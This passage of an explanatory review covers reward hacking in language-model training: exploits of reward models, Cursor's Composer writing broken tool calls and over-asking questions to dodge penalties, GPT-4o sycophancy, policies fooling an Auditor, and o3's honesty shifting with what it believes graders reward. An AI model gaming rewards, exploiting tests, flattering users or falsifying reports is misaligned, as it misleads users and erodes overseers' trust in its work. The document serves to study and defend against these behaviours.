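They also tested a verifier that accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on the answer's format. It always gave the same answer the same mark. Without a correction, training lowered accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, even though $J$ was positive for every format. With the corrections, accuracy rose to 31.2% and 31.9%.

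The formulas still can't handle every pattern of errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used a model's own typical mistakes as the answer key. The method based on false negatives failed there even with the true error rates. They found no test of either method against a trigger like "python". Such a trigger drives $J$ towards zero, and rescaling the reward can't restore information that the marks no longer contain.

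### Training a reward model against an attacker

A reward model has no answer key to compare with, so the developer has to look for its faults. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated the search:

1. Train an attacking model to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low.
2. Keep the answers on which the two disagree far more than usual.
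3. Pair each one with an ordinary answer, labelled as the better of the two.
4. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data and train the reward model again from scratch.

The attacks worked on three leading reward models of the time. Human judges confirmed that in between 79% and 100% of the attacks, the reward model had scored the worse answer higher. One reward model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the question, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation.

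Two rounds of this repair were enough to make the same attack fail. Language models trained with the repaired reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as usual. Their best performance was only slightly better, so the main benefit is that training stays safe for longer. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Bukharin and colleagues repair the reward model before the language model trains on it, which is simpler than editing the reward of a system already in use.

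The method relies on disagreement, so it misses any answer that both reward models overrate. Moderate disagreement is also a poor guide to quality. The correlation between disagreement and the true score was −0.70 on the attacks but only −0.05 on ordinary answers. Methods that lower the reward whenever reward models disagree would therefore add noise for most answers.

A defence against one attack may not stop another. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin found this for several kinds of attack, including misspellings, swapped words and unrelated sentences inserted into an answer (*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, 2026). Training against a combination of these attacks protected better than any single method, and the resulting reward models led to less reward hacking.

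### Auditing rewards during training

Beigi and colleagues leave the reward model as it is and add a second program, the Auditor, that checks whether a high score is deserved. In the first stage, a language model called the Hacker learns to write answers that get high scores and that the Auditor does not flag. Meanwhile, the Auditor learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from answers that people preferred. It reads the reward model's internal activations, which contain more information than the final score.

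In the second stage, the Auditor is fixed and a new policy trains on the reward

$$R\times A^{\gamma},$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, $A$ is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and $\gamma$ sets how severe the reduction is. In a test with 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, the reward model's average scores were almost equal, at 0.91 and 0.89. The Auditor's averages were 0.89 and 0.21. With $\gamma=2$, an answer with the average genuine scores keeps a reward of 0.72, and one with the average exploit scores keeps 0.04.

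The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The KL penalty, which is equivalent to planning for a limited worst-case reward, helped much less than auditing did.

| | Before training | No defence | KL penalty | Adversarially trained reward model | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to a user who is wrong | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Length of answers (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 261 | 198 | 157 |
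| Programs that exploit visible tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 36.4% | 18.4% |
| Programs that pass hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 37.3% | 38.4% |

Beigi and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the Hacker's examples without using the Auditor, to test whether the examples alone explained the gains. In that setup, 32.3% of programs exploited visible tests, so the Auditor itself accounts for much of the improvement.

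Auditing requires access to the reward model's internals, and the reward model must stay fixed. An Auditor trained on one kind of exploit may miss another. An Auditor trained to detect flattery was also good at detecting padding, but Auditors trained on either did only slightly better than chance on programming exploits.

Beigi and colleagues argue that a fixed Auditor is safe in the second stage because the Hacker has already searched extensively for ways to evade it. But the new policy's reward also rises with $A$, so its training also favors answers that fool the Auditor. Their experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a stronger policy might find exploits that the Hacker missed.

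## Changing the reward of a system already in use

A grader is easiest to audit and repair while it is still in the laboratory. Some companies also train on their customers' reactions, and a fault in those rewards can affect the public within hours.

### Training a coding assistant on its users

Cursor makes a program for writing software with AI, and Composer is its own coding model. In March 2026 the company described how it trains Composer on live use. It can simulate a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but not the programmer, so it takes the rewards from real ones. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

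1. Collect billions of tokens of interactions with the current version and turn the users' reactions into rewards.
2. Update the model's weights.
3. Run the new version on a set of tests, and release it if nothing has got significantly worse.

In a live comparison with the previous version, Composer's code stayed in users' projects 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay fell by 10.3%. These figures were reported without margins of error.

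Composer's training also exposed two faults in the reward, one of which involved tool calls. Composer has to call a tool to read a file or run a command, and the call fails if Composer writes it incorrectly. Cursor at first discarded the examples with failed calls. Suppose that Composer solves a certain kind of task 30% of the time, and that success earns 1 and failure −1. A real attempt then earns −0.4 on average, which is worse than the 0 from a broken call. Composer learned to write broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

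The other fault was that part of the reward depended on the code Composer changed, so Composer couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. It began to answer risky requests with clarifying questions. Some requests do need clarifying, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking, and the share of answers containing an edit dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward.

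This could easily have gone unnoticed with a measure like the survival of edits. Suppose 60 of every 100 requests are easy, with 95% of edits surviving, and 40 are hard, with 50% surviving. If Composer attempts them all, 77% of its edits survive. If it replies to every hard request with a question, 95% survive, although it does less work.

Both faults belong to the third of the four situations, a proxy reward that is fixed but wrong. The users hadn't changed their minds and nobody had tampered with their reactions. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such faults more likely but also easier to catch, because real users who want to get something done may object to results that would pass a benchmark. Each attempted hack then serves as a bug report. This is plausible for broken tool calls, which annoy people, but much less so for faults that people enjoy.

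### A fault that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had probably weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

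A small example shows how adding a reasonable reward can do this. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the main reward has weight $1-w$, the frank answer scores $0.8-0.3w$ and the flattering one $0.6+0.3w$. The frank answer still scores slightly higher at $w = 0.3$, but above $w = 1/3$ the flattering answer scores higher, and training then pushes the model steadily towards flattery.

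OpenAI's standard tests of the new version had looked good, and users who got it in live comparisons seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided a release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the positive results and released it. The live comparisons couldn't have revealed the sycophancy, because they measured much the same approval as the new reward did.

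GPT-4o fits the third situation too. The ratings were genuine, but they measured how an answer felt as people read it, and people also want true answers. GPT-4o may also partly fit the fourth situation, where the true reward changes, because people who are flattered for months may come to expect it.

### Forecasting what a new reward will do

Both companies trained on their rewards before finding out what those rewards encouraged. A developer can estimate some of this before training, using a rule familiar to biologists.

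Let $f$ be any measurable feature of an answer, such as its length. A training step multiplies the probability of each answer by some factor $\omega$, and because probabilities still add up to 1, the average of $\omega$ under the old model is 1. The change in the average of $f$ is therefore

$$\mathbb E[\omega f]-\mathbb E[f]=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,f),$$

with both averages taken under the old model. This is the main part of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. The feature doesn't have to earn any reward itself. It spreads if the answers that contain it are the ones that become more likely.

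Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, tested this on a kind of sycophancy. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a suggestion from "another person". They rewarded only correct answers and gave nothing extra for agreeing with the suggestion.

With four options, a model that can't do the sum has a 25% chance of guessing right. If the suggestions are right half the time, following one earns 0.5 on average and picking one of the other three options earns about 0.17, so agreement correlates with reward and becomes more common. If the suggestions are right a quarter of the time, following them makes no difference, and below that it earns less than picking another option. A model that already solves every sum gains nothing from following suggestions, even accurate ones. In the experiment, the models whose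 suggestions had been right at least half the time came to follow almost every wrong one. The sum of the covariances over 100 updates closely matched the measured change.

That calculation needs the updated model, because it uses $\omega$. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, make a forecast before any training has happened. For a small step with learning rate $\eta$, $\omega$ is about 1 plus $\eta$ times the answer's advantage, so the average of $f$ moves by about $\eta\operatorname{Cov}(f,r)$. Compare a run on the new reward with a run that keeps the old one, and the difference between them is

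$$\Delta \bar f\approx\kappa\operatorname{Cov}(f,\Delta r),\qquad \Delta r=r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}}.$$

The number $\kappa$ measures how far the training run moves the model. To compute the covariance, the developer samples some answers from the current model, scores them under both reward models, calculates the covariance for each prompt, and averages over the prompts.

### A forecast by hand

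Suppose a team thinks its chatbot uses too many headers, and trains a new reward model that subtracts 0.005 per header. As an unintended side effect, the new reward model also adds 0.01 for every hundred words. The current chatbot gives four answers to a prompt.

| Answer | Headers | Length (hundreds of words) | Change in reward, as planned | Change in reward, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
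| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | −0.02 | 0.03 |

If the reward had changed as planned, the covariance with the number of headers would have been −0.02 and with length −0.01. Wang and colleagues found values of $\kappa$ between 41 and 49 after 200 training steps. With $\kappa = 47$, the chatbot's average answer would go from 2 headers to about 1 and from 300 words to about 253. Length would fall because answers with headers tend to be longer.

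With the measured change, the covariance is 0 for headers and 0.01 for length. The number of headers stays the same and the answers grow by about 47 words. A team that checked only the header penalty, by deleting headers from answers and comparing the scores, would have expected shorter answers.

### How well the forecasts held up

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on a chatbot with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained eight reward models that each gave different values to headers, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources, plus a ninth that kept the old values for comparison. With each of the nine, they continued training six copies of the chatbot from different earlier runs, for a total of 54 runs of 200 steps each. They finalized every forecast before the first run.

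In two of the eight edits, the answers grew so long that 48% and 30% of them hit the length limit. A rule set in advance excluded those edits from the analysis. For the other six, the forecast had a consistent direction for 20 of the 24 changes in the four features, and all 20 of those changes went in the forecast direction. The covariance explained 82% of the changes in headers, list markers and length, while a forecast from the value of each feature alone explained 50%. For length, the forecast from value alone explained 7%, against 84% for the covariance.

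The 82% slightly overstates how well the rule works, because one value of $\kappa$ per feature was fitted to the results. The more realistic test used values of $\kappa$ from these runs to forecast the effect of three real upgrades, in which a reward model trained on more data or built on another base model replaced the old one. In that test, the rule explained 66%. Another weakness is that the excluded runs are ones a company would most want a warning about.

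Forecasting whether an edit improves the answers is harder. The study measured how far the old reward model overrated the answers compared with two stronger reward models. In the first 30 steps, the forecast put the six edits in almost the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the order had mostly reversed, with a correlation of −0.77. A team that chose the best-looking edit after a short trial would have chosen badly. However, the three real upgrades kept their order to the end.

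The reversal seems to happen because the model moves so far. Edits that lowered the value of headers, which the chatbot used heavily, moved it two to three times as far as forecast. Its answers had changed by then, so the covariance computed on the old ones no longer applied. When Wang and colleagues recomputed the covariance after 400 steps of a later experiment, the push from such an edit had doubled in one setting and changed direction in another. They recommend recomputing it at checkpoints and watching the KL divergence from the starting policy. A company on Cursor's schedule could do this several times a day.

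How quickly training changes a behaviour also depends on how common the behaviour is at the start. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar rule to predict the effects of reinforcement learning from the model before training, and compares the predictions with results from 318 training runs. Under this rule, the push a behaviour gets from each batch is proportional to its average advantage times the share of answers that contain it. With the same advantage, a behaviour in 1% of answers therefore initially changes 50 times more slowly than one in 50% of answers. This means a feature may look harmless in a short trial only because it is rare.

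To use the covariance rule on GPT-4o, OpenAI would have needed a sample of answers, the new ratings-based reward and a score for sycophancy. The calculation takes little compute, but somebody has to think of the feature first, and OpenAI wasn't tracking sycophancy. Comparing the new reward with a stronger reward model doesn't require a list of features, but it may miss sycophancy if the stronger model also rewards flattery.

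### When the model believes the reward has changed

The covariance rule covers changes that training causes. A model that has learned about graders, from training data or experience, might also change its behaviour because of what it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. In one of its examples, a user asks a model for a random odd number, and a stray block of data in the prompt mentions a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons about the grader and answers 4.

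Prompts like that are an unreliable test, because a model may be suspicious of what it reads there. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages. They made two copies of the same model. One read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other read the reverse. The measure is

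$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_1-\text{rate}_2,$$

where the rates are how often each copy uses comprehensions rather than loops.

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership instead would have a negative gap. A model that had only been trained on a lot of text about comprehensions would use them equally often in both copies, so its gap would be zero. The test therefore needed two copies and two authorities. In other versions, the rival authority was the user, or an invented EU regulation that served as a control.

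They applied the test to several stages of a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to rise as training went on. When they set the other authorities against each other, the gaps stayed small and comparatively flat, so the model wasn't just becoming more obedient in general.

The next tests measured honesty instead of coding style. In one, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report to a regulator. The early version of o3 behaved much the same whether it thought the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task, but the late version's honesty depended heavily on that belief. A company that changed its grader could therefore change the honesty of such a model without meaning to, even if the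 model had earlier scored well on an honesty test.

To check the measure, they ran it on models whose tendencies they knew. An open model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its rewards had a gap of 86 points on comprehensions, up from 33 before that training. The gap changed far less in a second such model, which had learned to exploit its rewards less strongly. They also trained three models to please the user, the grader or the leadership, and the test identified the right authority each time on short Python tasks.

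The evidence about training still comes from one run, and from a version of o3 that OpenAI didn't release. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training with a verifier. The reason could be the model, the amount of reinforcement learning it had, or details of the test, so it is too early to treat reward-seeking as a general result of such training. The test also can't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval as an end in itself from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

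### Training on many different rewards

An obvious way to prepare a model for new rewards is to train it on many different ones. However, *Physics of RL*, a post that describes a toy model of training, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

Suppose a developer can run at most 10,000 updates. If they are all on one task, the model can practise a trick that works only on that task 10,000 times. Spreading them over 100 tasks reduces this to about 100 times for each such trick. All 10,000 updates can still reinforce the habit of working out what the grader rewards, if practice on one task carries over to the others.

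The post models this with equations for how often a model reasons about reward and how fast it improves with and without such reasoning. In its simulations, even a habit that is very rare at the start can become dominant if training covers enough environments. This result depends mainly on the assumptions that reasoning about reward gives better results on average and that it transfers between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The toy model also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a model that reasons about reward, which its author considers unrealistic.

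Commenters on the post objected that arithmetic and careful reasoning are also useful in many environments, so varied training should favour them for the same reason. Varied training rewards general strategies, but whether a model learns reward-seeking depends on what else it could learn and how difficult each option is. Another commenter thought the post's model should include the extra effort of reasoning about reward, which would not be worthwhile wherever the direct skill is still necessary. Only experiments can settle these arguments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a framework for such experiments, including a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

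A model trained to adapt to new goals may learn to do what the user or developer has asked for, as when a reward-conditioned policy receives the new goal as an input, or it may learn to guess what the grader will reward. These two kinds of model look alike during training because they behave differently only when the grader is wrong. Stating the goal openly should make guessing less useful, but if a faulty grader rewards something else, training will still favour the model that guesses. A developer who adds variety to training should therefore probably include tasks where the grader and the stated goal disagree, and check by means other than the grader which one the model follows.

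### When people change their minds

Even a perfect record of what people want may be out of date by the time a company trains on it. Keswani and colleagues, in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), asked more than 400 people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the questions in later sessions. On average, people changed their answers around 6% to 20% of the time. Simple models of a person's choices also predicted that person's answers less accurately in later sessions.

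People can change their answers without changing their minds. If someone has a firm view but slips on a fraction $e$ of questions at random, two answers to the same question differ with probability $2e(1-e)$, so slips on about 5% of questions produce a 10% rate of changed answers. To distinguish slips from real drift, a developer can compare answers given a week apart with answers given three months apart. Slips produce the same rate of change over both intervals, while drift produces a higher rate over the longer one. The developer should average more answers, including old ones, if the changes come from slips, but discard the old ones if they come from drift. A router's restart schedule similarly depends on how much variation is expected.

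Both responses assume that people change on their own. But in the dynamic-reward MDP of Carroll and colleagues, the model behind the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, the system's actions can change the preferences it will later be judged by. A milder example shows how much the choice of which preferences to judge by matters. A chatbot helps a student in ten sessions, each time with either hints or a full solution. At first the student values hints at 2 and solutions at 1. After getting one solution, the student loses patience with hints and from then on values hints at 0 and solutions at 3.

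| Standard | Always hints | Always solutions | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's view at each session | 20 | 28 | Solutions |
| The student's first view | 20 | 10 | Hints |
| The view the student ends up with | 20 | 30 | Solutions |
| The view the student would have had without the chatbot's influence | 20 | 10 | Hints |

A company that trains on ratings over the whole course is using the first row. It would see satisfaction rise by 40%, but it couldn't tell from its figures that the chatbot had created the taste it was satisfying. If the chatbot looked only one session ahead, it would have no incentive to change students' tastes and would stay with hints. But if new students liked solutions even slightly better than hints, this chatbot would give solutions and change their tastes anyway.

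A more cautious rule allows a change only if both versions of the student would approve. If the chatbot now gives hints, switching to solutions fails this test because the original student would lose 10. If it already gives solutions, switching back also fails because the changed student would lose 30. The rule therefore preserves the effects that a system already in use has had on its users.

### Which preferences should count

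The argument for using a person's present preferences is that people are entitled to change their minds, and a company needs a good reason to overrule them. The student, for example, may have an exam tomorrow and no longer need hints. But a system judged by present preferences is rewarded for changing them, as the first row of the table shows.

Earlier preferences are a better guide when someone has asked for help sticking to a plan, such as giving up gambling. But a system that always followed them would stop people from learning, for example by never offering opera to a forty-year-old who disliked it at twenty.

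In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends a compromise in which a decision gives some weight to the values of past, present and future selves. If the changed student has weight $w$ and the original one $1-w$, hints are worth $20(1-w)$ and solutions $10(1-w)+30w$, so solutions are better if $w$ is above a quarter. The weights are a matter of judgement, though, and the calculation assumes that both students use the same scale. If the chatbot makes people give higher ratings without making them better off, the changed self gets more influence than it should.

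Others would ask what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this for AI in 2004, called "coherent extrapolated volition". This approach handles flattery well, since few people would choose on reflection to be told that their bad ideas are good. But developers can't collect ratings from a hypothetical better-informed user, so they have to use their guess about what that user would say as another proxy.

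*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that an AI system should meet standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have agreed on, rather than aim to satisfy preferences. A tutor's job is to help students learn, so a school could judge the chatbot by whether its students can solve next month's problems on their own. This avoids choosing between the two students, but parents, teachers and the company that sells the chatbot may not agree on what a tutor is for.
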